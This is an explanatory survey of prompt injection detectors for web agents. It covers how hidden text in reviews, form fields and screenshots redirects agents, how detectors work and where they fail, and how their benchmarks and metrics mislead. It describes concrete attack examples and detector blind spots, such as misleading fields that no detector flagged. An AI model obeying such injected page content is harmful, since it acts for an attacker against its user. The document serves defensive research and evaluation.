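# Prompt injection detectors and web agents: how detectors have been tested, and how they should be

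## What does a prompt injection detector do in a web agent?

A prompt injection detector is a classifier that labels untrusted text or images as containing an injection or not. A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task on the web by reading pages and then clicking, typing and navigating. A detector can help a web agent because the agent reads whatever is on a page, and on many sites some of that content comes from strangers, such as reviewers, advertisers and forum members. Developers built most detectors for chatbots, emails and the outputs of software tools. Until late 2025, nobody had systematically tested them on the whole pages and screenshots that web agents process.

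### Prompt injection

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. In an application, the prompt combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any document or web page the software adds. Prompt injection is content placed in the prompt to make the model do what an attacker wants instead of what the user asked. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party.

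A prompt injection is direct when the user is the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a shop's chatbot out of the shop's rules. It is indirect when a third party puts the content where the system will later read it, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, among other systems.

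Suppose a user asks a web agent to add the cheapest kettle on a shop's site to the basket. An otherwise ordinary customer review contains a sentence telling AI assistants to pick a particular, more expensive kettle. A human shopper would ignore that sentence, but an agent that obeyed it would add the wrong kettle.

A model can obey instructions in a kettle review because nothing marks the review as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever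 fix the problem completely. Developers can mark off the page text with delimiters or label it as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Some agents fall for injections much more often than others, depending on the model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026) tested persuasion techniques on cloned websites. The injections diverted six then-frontier models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

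### One step of a web agent

An agent works in a loop. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, write one turn of it as

a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, H_t)

Here f is the model and t is the step number. The observation o_t is whatever the agent receives about the page at step t, p_u is the user's request, p_s is the system prompt, and H_t is the list of actions the agent has already taken, which some agents leave out. The output a_t is an action with its arguments, such as clicking element 14 or typing "kettle" into the search box. The software around the model carries out the action, the page changes, and the next observation is taken from the changed page.

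An attacker who writes a kettle review can change only the observation o_t, not the user prompt p_u or the system prompt p_s, so a detector in a web agent inspects the observation. The altered observation leads the agent to take a different action. This can also affect later steps, because the wrong action may lead to another page the attacker controls and enters the history as if it were part of the plan. Some attacks depend on such a chain. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to its user's Reddit profile and replaces the email address with the attacker's, so that the attacker receives the verification codes.

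The contents of o_t differ between agents. They may be the page's raw HTML, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, which is a simplified outline of roles, labels and states that browsers keep for screen readers. Sometimes software draws a numbered box on the screenshot around every element the agent can click, and may add a text list of the numbered elements. Some agents also receive the page's images with captions written by a separate model. An agent can receive several of these at once.

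The forms in which an agent can read a page differ greatly in length. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows a form field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. The tree can be incomplete, however, because many sites leave buttons unlabelled. The numbered boxes work well until a page has hundreds of small targets, as in a date picker, where the labels overlap and make the picture unreadable. Builders have therefore chosen different forms. Among the research agents named in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MindAct reads filtered HTML, AgentOccam reads accessibility trees and UI-TARS reads screenshots. The paper's own benchmark provides every page in four views, the fourth being Markdown, a plain-text version with light formatting.

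The choice of view matters for detection because converting a page from one form to another can delete or change an injection. White text on a white background is present in the HTML but invisible in the screenshot, while words drawn in an image are visible in the screenshot but missing from the HTML. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they built their four views. If an injection did not survive in all four, they moved it elsewhere on the page and rendered the page again, and after three failures they discarded the page. A detector that reads the HTML for an agent that looks at screenshots can flag an injection the agent never saw and miss one it did see.

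### Where the detector sits, and what a flag does

The simplest arrangement puts the detector in front of the model. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes this setup for ordinary applications. The detector checks each query before it reaches the model, blocks those it flags and forwards the rest unchanged. Much of the appeal is that the model doesn't need to be retrained. The detector can be run by the application's developer, or by the company that serves the model, for all its customers. Detection is harder for the provider, because its detector must also avoid flagging ordinary chat.

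In a web agent, this placement slows every step, because every step can bring a new page. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the detector in parallel with the agent. The detector is a guard model, meaning that it is itself a language or vision-language model. The guard and the agent receive the page at the same moment, and the guard decides whether to permit the agent's next action while the agent is still working it out. A gate holds the action until the guard has decided. The two sizes of guard took 2.15 and 3.24 seconds, and the agents took between 5.43 and 7.74 seconds to produce an action, so the guard normally finishes first and the user waits no longer than before. Putting the same guards in front of the model would have lengthened each step by between a quarter and three fifths.

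Google has shipped a similar detector. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees, in parallel with planning, and blocks actions based on content it judges to be an attack.

In the parallel arrangement, the model may already have read the injection by the time the detector flags it, so only the gate can stop a redirected plan from being carried out on the website. That is enough if the task ends there, but less reassuring if the agent continues with the injection still in its context.

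The developer has to decide what a flag triggers. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent stops interacting with the website. In *WebAgentGuard*, the system asks the user, and the task ends if the user refuses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in November 2025 that its classifiers scan all untrusted content entering the model's context and that a flag changes how Claude behaves. A developer could also remove the flagged passage and let the agent continue with the rest of the page. This would be the best outcome in the kettle case, because the review disappears and the user still gets the cheapest kettle, but it requires a detector that can locate the passage. Chen, Cao and their co-authors say they judge whole observations because checking a page piece by piece takes repeated model calls.

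This choice determines whether a false alarm ends the user's task or only interrupts it with a question. On harmless tasks from WebArena, a set of mock websites for testing agents, the larger *WebAgentGuard* model slightly lowered the share of tasks the agents completed. The drop was larger on the shopping site, where tasks take longer chains of actions. Letting the user confirm once that a wrongly flagged page was safe recovered part of the drop.

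A detector often runs alongside two other kinds of defence, and results for any one of the three are weak evidence about the others. One is training the agent's own model to resist injections. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude during training for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web content. The other is separation by design, which keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans or approves actions. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, for example, is a second model that can veto an action and, according to Parker, receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered page content.

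### How to count a detector's mistakes

Suppose a test set holds 100 attacked pages and 1,000 clean ones, and a detector gives these (invented) answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked pages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean pages | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of attacked pages that the detector flags, here 80%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacked pages that it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean pages that it flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

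Precision starts from the flags. Of the 130 flagged pages 80 held an attack, so precision is 62%. F1 merges precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That comes to 0.70 here. Accuracy, the share of all pages that the detector labels correctly, is 94%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 91% on this set.

TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single row of the table, so the number of clean pages in the test set doesn't affect them, but it does affect precision and F1. With 100 clean pages instead of 1,000, the same detector would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. F1 scores from test sets with different proportions of clean pages are therefore not comparable, even if the tests are otherwise the same.

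Many detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *PIShield* (2025) presents one such detector, which flags an input when its score exceeds the threshold, and plots how FPR and FNR change with the threshold. Suppose that, at a stricter threshold, the detector in the table flags only 10 of the clean pages and 55 of the attacked ones. Its FPR is now 1%, so its "TPR at 1% FPR" is 55%. F1 has fallen only from 0.70 to 0.67, although false alarms have fallen by four fifths.

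Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to find injections in the HTML view of *BrowseSafe++*. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 89.32 (on a scale to 100) and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 86.50, but GPT-5.5 flagged 20.99% of the clean pages, compared with 4.03% for Opus 5.5. For an agent that stops at every flag, Opus 5.5 is probably the better choice despite its lower F1.

Another measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn attacked page scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Most of the area comes from thresholds nobody would use, where the detector flags a tenth or a half of all clean pages, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor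 TPR at 1% FPR.

Even a 1% limit on false positives may be too lenient. Jacob and colleagues set the limit at 0.1% because there is far more harmless traffic than attack traffic. At that limit, their detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in their own benchmark, while PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, caught 9.4%. The test set in the table would be too small to measure detection at that limit, because 0.1% of its clean pages is one page.

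All these numbers describe the detector. Attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, describes the whole system, and a good or bad ASR can have several causes. Anthropic let an automated attacker make up to 100 attempts in each test environment and measured an ASR of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% for the same model with the company's newer safeguards. Those safeguards combine better classifiers with a better response when a classifier flags something, so readers can't infer the classifiers' TPR from the drop in ASR.

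## How do general-purpose detectors work?

General-purpose detectors, which were not built specifically for web pages, differ in what they treat as a sign of an attack. Most text detectors look for a command in a place that should contain only data. This makes sense for an encyclopedia article or a bank statement, but a command is a weaker sign of an attack on a web page. Web pages are full of harmless commands to the visitor ("sign in", "choose a size"), and an attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any command.

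### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Known-answer detection uses a language model's tendency to follow injected commands to detect them. Yohei Nakajima suggested it in a social media post in 2022. The detector generates a random string, the secret key, and writes an instruction to repeat the key once while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text and sends everything to a language model, called the detection model. If the key is missing from the output, the detector flags the text, on the assumption that the model followed a command in it instead.

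The method needs no examples of attacks and no knowledge of the user's task, but it works only if the injected command distracts the detection model from the very simple job of repeating the key. A model that resists injections well will still repeat the key, so it can miss attacks that a less resistant model would detect.

For this reason, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, fine-tune the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections, meaning that they train an existing model further for this one purpose. They set up the training as a game against a simulated attacker, with this objective:

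min over g { average of max over x_c [ −ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_c)) − α·ℓ(y_e, f(s_t ‖ x_c)) ] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_t)) }

Here g is the detection model and f is the application's model. The instruction s_d tells the model to repeat the key k, and s_t is the instruction for the application's intended task. The clean text is x_t, the text with an injection is x_c, and y_e is the output the attacker wants from f. The symbol ‖ joins two texts. The loss ℓ is small when the model is likely to produce the output listed first in the brackets, and α and β weight the terms. The first average is over pairs of an intended task and an injected task, and the second is over clean texts.

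The simulated attacker chooses x_c to maximise the square bracket, which means making both losses in it small. The detection model then still repeats the key, so the injection goes undetected, while the application carries out the injected task. The defender adjusts g to minimise the whole expression, which trains the detection model to omit the key when the text contains an injection and repeat it when the text is clean. The α term doesn't contain g, so training the detector can't change it. Its purpose is to keep the simulated attacks effective against the application, since an injection that evades detection but does nothing would be of little use for training.

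Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so the training alternates between improving the attack and improving the detection model. Each round picks one task as the injected task and treats the others as intended tasks. It then searches for attacked texts that succeed against the current detection model, and trains the model on them together with clean texts. To save computation, the search varies only one short string, which all the attacked texts in the round share. The simulated attacker knows the secret key, which a real attacker would not know.

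DataSentinel relies on the injected task being different from the intended one. An attacker who wants the same task done with a different result can sometimes achieve this by altering data, without injecting any instruction. Liu, Jia and colleagues report that their detector is less effective in that case. This situation is ordinary for web agents. For example, an agent can be misled about which form field to use.

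### Asking a model directly

A simpler approach is to ask a capable model whether a text contains an injection. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts an off-the-shelf model in front of the agent as a judge. If the judge finds an injection, it copies out the injected passage, and software deletes that passage before the agent reads the rest. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

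Shi and colleagues expect the judge to recognise injections because they often look like instructions or have an obviously malicious aim. Where neither is the case, the judge may still detect that a passage doesn't fit the user's request, but only if it is given that request. Liu and colleagues test a reduced version of PromptArmor in *WAInjectBench*, the web-agent benchmark from the previous section. Their prompt gives GPT-4o the text without the user's task and asks for a 0 or a 1. This version also removes nothing from the page.

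Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a judge model that is asked whether a prompt contains an injection, and flags the prompt if it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The judge isn't shown the system prompt or the conversation history, which the paper treats as not particularly relevant to that question. But the paper deals with attacks on tool calls, where the goal is often to send private information to the attacker. That is easier to recognise without context than an attempt to make an agent buy a different product.

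A judge's training and prompt determine what it classifies as an injection. GPT-3.5 had not learned the term "prompt injection", and in Shi and colleagues' test it missed 60% of the attacked inputs. Adding a definition to the prompt reduced the miss rate to 16% but raised the false alarm rate from 0.06% to 11%. The exact prompt mattered much less with newer models. Shi and colleagues also found that a model can detect injections that it would follow as an agent. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4.1 agent succeeded about 55% of the time, but the same model missed almost none of them as a judge.

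### Classifiers trained on examples

The other common approach is to collect attacked and harmless texts, label them, and train a classifier to tell them apart. What the classifier flags as an attack then depends on which texts were collected.

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) converted each text to an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared three embedding models, which produce between 384 and 1,536 numbers per text. They then trained standard classifiers on the embeddings, using 80% of a collection of 467,057 prompts, of which just under a quarter were malicious. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear separation between malicious and harmless prompts. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and doesn't need a straight dividing line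 between the classes.

This may not carry over to web pages. The collection consists of prompts for chatbots, including published jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules), and hardly resembles product reviews or form labels. An embedding also summarises the whole text, so a long page about kettles with one injected sentence will probably have much the same embedding as any other page about kettles. Later results for this method may not show it at its best, because Liu and colleagues use the smallest of the three embedding models with logistic regression, which was the weakest of the nine combinations in the original paper, and train it on only 1,000 texts.

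Fine-tuned encoders detect injections with a single model. An encoder is a language model that reads a text and produces a label or a set of numbers rather than a written reply. According to *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), Protect AI's detector and the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard both start from an encoder called DeBERTa-v3-base. The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 only labels text as harmless or malicious. These models are small and fast. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the model that Liu and colleagues use for known-answer detection.

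The drawback is a short context window. Protect AI's and Meta's encoders read at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, and the HTML of a single page can be many times longer. A developer who cuts the text off at the limit leaves the rest of the page unchecked. The tests in *PIShield* instead split long inputs into segments, ran the detector on each, and flagged the whole input if any segment was flagged. This covers the whole text, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of segments. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-segment pages (1 − 0.99^20).

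Encoders also learn shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) tested Protect AI's second model on a harmless question about whether one can ignore a warning in some code. The model put most of its attention on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection. Flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack is called over-defense.

To fix this, they first train the model in the ordinary way on about 77,000 labelled texts, then feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flags must be a shortcut. GPT-4o-mini writes 1,000 harmless texts around random combinations of these tokens, and they add these texts to the training data for another round. The group later released the detector as PIGuard.

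This corrects for individual words, but a harmless sentence can resemble an attack in other ways, such as by giving an order. The training data also contained little that looks like a web page. Li and Liu generated extra injections in 17 formats that were rare in the public datasets, including HTML and Markdown, but these came to only 435 texts, or about 26 per format.

### Reading a model's internal state

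Some detectors look at what happens inside a language model while it reads the text. The idea is that a model about to follow an injected command will be in a different state from one still working on the user's task.

Attention Tracker uses the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Hung and colleagues noticed that, in some heads, the last token of the prompt pays less attention to the original instruction when the data contains an injection. They call this the distraction effect. To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second set by adding a basic injection to each. They kept a head if

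(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

where μ is the average attention that the head pays to the instruction and σ is the standard deviation. A head therefore has to separate the two sets by a wide margin. When a new text comes in, the detector averages the attention to the instruction over the chosen heads and flags the text if this "focus score" is below a threshold.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) corrects several points in this account. Hung and colleagues' public code divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data, a step missing from their paper's formula. Choosing the heads requires labelled examples, so the method isn't really "training-free", though Hung and colleagues describe it that way. The focus score takes no extra run of the model, but storing the attention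 maps raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at 2,048 tokens. A more careful implementation could avoid much of this increase by keeping only the last token's attention.

More seriously, they found that the distraction effect doesn't hold everywhere. They tested the method on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as a mock bank account and receive long, structured outputs. The focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped. In one of the models, attention to the instruction increased under attack in 42% of the heads, all of which Attention Tracker's selection rule discards. The exact share is uncertain because the sample had only 51 inputs. A classifier that could use every head did much better when they trained it on AgentDojo itself, which suggests that attention carries a signal there, but a different one from that in short texts.

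TaskTracker, introduced in *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. It records them after the model has read only the user's task, and again after the model has also read the external text. A linear classifier then uses the difference between the two sets to predict whether the model has picked up a new task. The classifier was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, with no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, on the idea that any ordinary request inserted into them, such as a trivia question, already counts as drift from the user's task.

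This choice is deliberate, because Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a model should never execute any instruction in its data, so obeying even a harmless one is a malfunction. In their tests, the classifier responded more to questions phrased as direct instructions than to the same questions occurring naturally in text. This helps on web pages, where many commands are part of the normal text, but it makes the result depend on how the particular model interprets them.

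PIShield examines external text without comparing it to the user's task. It passes the text through Llama-3.1-8B, takes the internal vector of the last token at one layer, and classifies it with logistic regression. The developers trained it on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on held-out examples. Some of the training texts ran to 10,000 words, far longer than an encoder can read at once. The argument for ignoring the user's task is that detectors looking for a shift away from it may miss a closely related injection, such as one that asks for a wrong answer to the user's question. PIShield relies instead on the injection being an instruction of some kind, so it may mistake a harmless instruction for an attack.

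All three methods need access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside developers. A developer can run a smaller open model alongside the agent and inspect its internals instead, as *PIShield* suggests. But the detector then measures how the open model reacts to the page, and the agent's own model may react differently.

### Comparing the text with the user's task

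If harmless texts also contain instructions, a detector could check whether an instruction fits the task. PromptSleuth, by Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), uses a language model to summarise the intended task and every task it finds in the untrusted input in two to five words each, such as "send email". The model then labels each task it found as related or unrelated to the intended one, and an unrelated task counts as an injection. The summaries are meant to remove an attack's wording but keep its purpose.

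Wang and colleagues give two different versions of the rule. Their printed prompt flags an input if any two tasks are unrelated, while their pseudocode flags a task only if it is unrelated to all the others. Suppose a user wants an agent to find the cheapest kettle and email the link to a friend. A passage about comparing kettles is related to finding the kettle but not to sending email, so the prompt's rule would flag it and the pseudocode's would not.

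The summaries also cause errors. The summarising model may reduce "write an email" and "send an email" to the same task, although only the second sends anything. It may also mistake data that looks like a task for a real one, which caused false alarms with GPT-4.1-mini and far fewer with GPT-5-mini. Whole web pages would probably cause more of these mistakes. A shop's page, for example, invites visitors to join a mailing list, apply for a job and follow the company on social media, none of which is related to buying a kettle.

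*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison using attention. It divides inputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with one that supports it, and those with no instruction. In its example of a supporting instruction, a grammar tool tells a writing assistant to use the active voice. A detector that flags every instruction would block that instruction too.

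AlignSentinel collects the attention between each input token and each token in the user's request, as a vector of values from every head in every layer. One variant averages these vectors and gives the result to a small neural network. The other passes each vector through the first layers of the network before averaging, so that unusual local patterns are less likely to be averaged out. Jia and colleagues found that the second variant generally works better. They also found that detectors trained with three classes catch more attacks than those trained with two, probably because supporting and conflicting instructions can be worded similarly.

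Both variants end by averaging vectors over the whole input. In a tool response of a few sentences, an injection makes up a large part of that average. On a page of 10,000 tokens, an injection of 20 tokens contributes 0.2% of the vectors. The paper's tests don't show how much this matters, because its benchmark consists of prompts and tool responses generated with GPT-4o, including those in the domain labelled "Web".

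### Image detectors

Far less work exists on detecting injections in images. For *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues mostly adapted the text methods. They asked GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, whether an image contained an injection, using almost the same prompt as for text. They also trained a logistic regression on embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as comparable lists of numbers, and fine-tuned LLaVA as a yes-or-no classifier.

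The prompted models have to read or recognise an attack, so they can find only visible ones. The trained detectors' harmless examples were 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, and a screenshot looks unlike those whether or not it contains an attack. The version of CLIP used here also shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes most of the text on a web page unreadable.

JailGuard, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, works without training a classifier. It makes several altered copies of an image and gives a vision-language model the same prompt with each copy. In *WAInjectBench*, the prompt is a request to describe the image. JailGuard flags the image if the answers differ by more than a set threshold.

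The reasoning comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to fool a model. Such changes tend to be fragile, so altering the image should disrupt them and make the model's answers inconsistent. However, a clearly written command in a pop-up remains readable in a slightly altered copy, and the model may well describe it the same way each time. Screenshots can also cause false alarms, because they contain so much that a model may mention different details when it describes the same harmless page twice.

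### Two passages from a shop's page

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the cheapest kettle for home delivery. The shop's page has a harmless notice (invented here) that reads "Ignore the delivery estimate above if you are collecting in store." An attacker who controls the page has also added a form field. Its label, similar to an example in *WAInjectBench*, describes the field as the right place to enter an address. If the agent types the user's address there, the attacker receives it. The label gives no command, and its wording could belong to a genuine field.

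The table shows what one would expect from the way each detector works. These are not test results.

| Detector | Harmless notice | Misleading field |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection, DataSentinel | Probably passes, as the command is unlikely to displace the key | Passes, as there is no command to follow |
| Prompted judge | Probably passes, as a capable model understands the notice | Probably passes, as the label sounds ordinary and fits the request |
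| Embedding classifier | Depends on the training texts | Probably passes unless the training texts included such labels |
| Fine-tuned encoder | May raise a false alarm because of "ignore" | Passes, as there are no suspicious words |
| Attention Tracker, TaskTracker | May raise a false alarm if the model takes the notice as an instruction to itself | Probably passes, as the model is still working on the user's task |
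| PIShield | May raise a false alarm, as the notice is an instruction | Probably passes, as the label is not an instruction |
| PromptSleuth, AlignSentinel | Probably passes, as delivery is part of the order | Passes, as entering an address is part of the order |

Some of the detectors catch the notice and others miss it, and knowing the user's task helps a detector catch it. All of them miss the field, and PromptSleuth and AlignSentinel treat it as safe because it closely fits the user's task. There is some direct evidence for the right-hand column, since none of the five text detectors that Liu and colleagues tested flagged any of their 186 fields of this kind. An image detector would do no better, because these fields leave the screenshot unchanged.

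Running several detectors and stopping if any of them flags a passage can't help when none of them does. A detector would need other information, such as where the form sends the address or whether the page already has a field for it.

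## How were these detectors first tested?

Researchers first tested prompt injection detectors on short texts, such as single sentences, emails, news articles and the outputs of software tools. Companies also publish scores for their own detectors, but outsiders often can't check them. For example, Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that the published results for Protect AI's second model come from a private test set. The detectors' reputations therefore rest mostly on a few public tests from 2023 to 2025.

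### Short language tasks

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. Their benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, uses seven standard language tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam and summarising. Each task has 100 texts from a public dataset, most of them only a sentence or two long.

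To create an attack, the researchers add the instruction and data of one task to a text from another. For instance, a message for a spam filter may end with a request to rate the sentiment of a film review. Seven intended tasks and seven injected ones give 49 combinations, each with 100 attacked texts. The full set has 4,900 attacked texts and 700 clean ones. The clean texts are the same ones that receive the injections. With these matched controls, a detector can't separate the two classes by topic or style.

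The table gives results for the strongest of the study's five attacks, which combines several known tricks. The ranges are over the seven intended tasks.

| Detector | What it checks | Attacks missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How unlikely the text looks to a language model | 77–100% | 0–3% |
| Windowed perplexity | The same, piece by piece | 40–99% | 0–4% |
| Response check | Whether the application's answer suits its task | 15–100% | 0–13% |
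| Prompted GPT-4 | Whether GPT-4 would let the text through | 0% | 15–93% |
| Known-answer detection | Whether GPT-4 still repeats the secret key | 0–12% | 0–7% |

Perplexity fails because an injected sentence is usually ordinary, well-formed English. The response check works for a spam filter, which should answer only "spam" or "not spam", but it works poorly for summarization, because almost any text could be a summary. GPT-4 raised most of its false alarms on hate speech and spam. It was prompted to decide whether to let the text through to a chatbot, so it may have flagged these texts for their content.

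Known-answer detection looked best, but it did much worse against some of the weaker attacks. In one test, the injected task was sentiment analysis and the texts came from the grammar task. The detector caught every attack that put a special character before the injection, which is the simplest part of the strongest attack, but it missed between 53% and 86% of three other attacks. Most of the attacks it missed also succeeded against the application. A detector that catches the strongest attack may therefore miss weaker ones, particularly if it relies on the injection being disruptive.

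Liu and colleagues later tested DataSentinel, their fine-tuned version of known-answer detection, on the same seven tasks, using nine attacks and 35,700 attacked texts. DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the attacks in any setting and flagged one of the 700 clean texts. The original known-answer method flagged up to 10% of the clean texts in a task, and Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged between 60% and 100%.

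These are excellent results for DataSentinel, but 700 clean texts are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. One false alarm in 700 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, which would be high for an agent that reads hundreds of pages a day. DataSentinel also missed 87% of the attacks in one case where the attacker adapted to it and the intended and injected tasks were both sentiment analysis.

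The same experiments gave an early sign that detectors might wrongly flag unfamiliar kinds of text. Liu and colleagues trained an embedding classifier on texts from the summarisation dataset. It flagged none of the clean texts in the summarisation task but 73% of those in the hate speech task.

### Emails, articles and tool outputs

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) used texts more like those that carry indirect injections. Its benchmark, BIPIA, has five tasks. Three involve answering questions about emails, news articles and tables, and the other two are summarising news and fixing code using material from a programming forum. Yi and colleagues wrote 250 malicious instructions and placed them at the beginning, middle and end of the texts. The benchmark's test set has 86,250 prompts.

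Some of the instructions are for an unrelated task, some change how the model answers the user's question, and others serve a specific malicious purpose, such as promoting fake antivirus software. Yi and colleagues left out attacks that could harm people's health or property. The inputs for their "web QA" task are the text of news articles, without the menus, forms and comments that surround it on a web page.

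Yi and colleagues used BIPIA, which wasn't designed to test detectors, to test 25 language models. The models followed 12% of the injections on average. GPT-4 was the most vulnerable, at 31%, and more capable models generally did worse. The team also made a clean version of the benchmark, which they used to check whether a defence made the model's answers worse. They couldn't use it to count false alarms because they had no detector.

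Other researchers then used BIPIA to compare detectors. Li and Liu, for example, took some of their attacks from BIPIA but their harmless texts from other datasets, so a detector could score higher by picking up on differences between the datasets that have nothing to do with injections. Liu (2026) later found, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, that Li and Liu had also trained their own detector on data that included BIPIA inputs.

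*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection (2025)* uses BIPIA differently. The researchers first ran their detector on the external texts, then attacked two language models with the texts it let through. Their attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of samples, so it depends on both the detector's misses and the model's own resistance. In Yi and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo followed 26% of the injections without a defence. If a detector missed half of the injections at random, the attack success rate would be 13%, which looks far better than the detector's 50% miss rate.

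AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools, has the same problem. As Liu describes it, it has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. An attacker could write in parts of the simulated data, such as the description of a calendar event, and always wants the agent to take an action, such as sending money.

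AgentDojo also includes a baseline defence in which a detector checks every tool output before the agent reads it. This is much closer to a web agent's situation than testing on separate sentences, because a false alarm at any step can stop the whole task. The 97 tasks produce 339 tool outputs, or about 3.5 per task. A detector that flags 5% of harmless outputs would interfere with roughly 16% of harmless tasks, if its errors are independent.

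But AgentDojo mainly measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wants. Shire and Kim object that these end-to-end results, in both BIPIA and AgentDojo, don't separate the detector's behaviour from the model's. The results also don't show how many harmless inputs the detector flags. According to *PIArena (2026)*, agent benchmarks often need complicated setups, which may be why detector developers have mostly tested on fixed collections of text.

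### Harmless texts and false alarms

Li and Liu published NotInject, a test set of harmless texts that look suspicious, together with their detector, InjecGuard. To build the test set, they listed words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

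NotInject contains no attacks, so Li and Liu measured performance on attacks and on ordinary harmless texts separately. The table converts their accuracy figures into false-positive and true-positive rates.

| Detector | FPR on NotInject | FPR on ordinary texts | TPR on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI's second model | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial detector | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
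| Llama Guard 3, a general safety model | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard would look excellent in a test with only attacks, and Llama Guard 3 would look excellent in a test with only harmless texts. Li and Liu rank the detectors by their average accuracy across the three columns. This average can mislead, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 66.7%, ahead of Protect AI's 63.8%.

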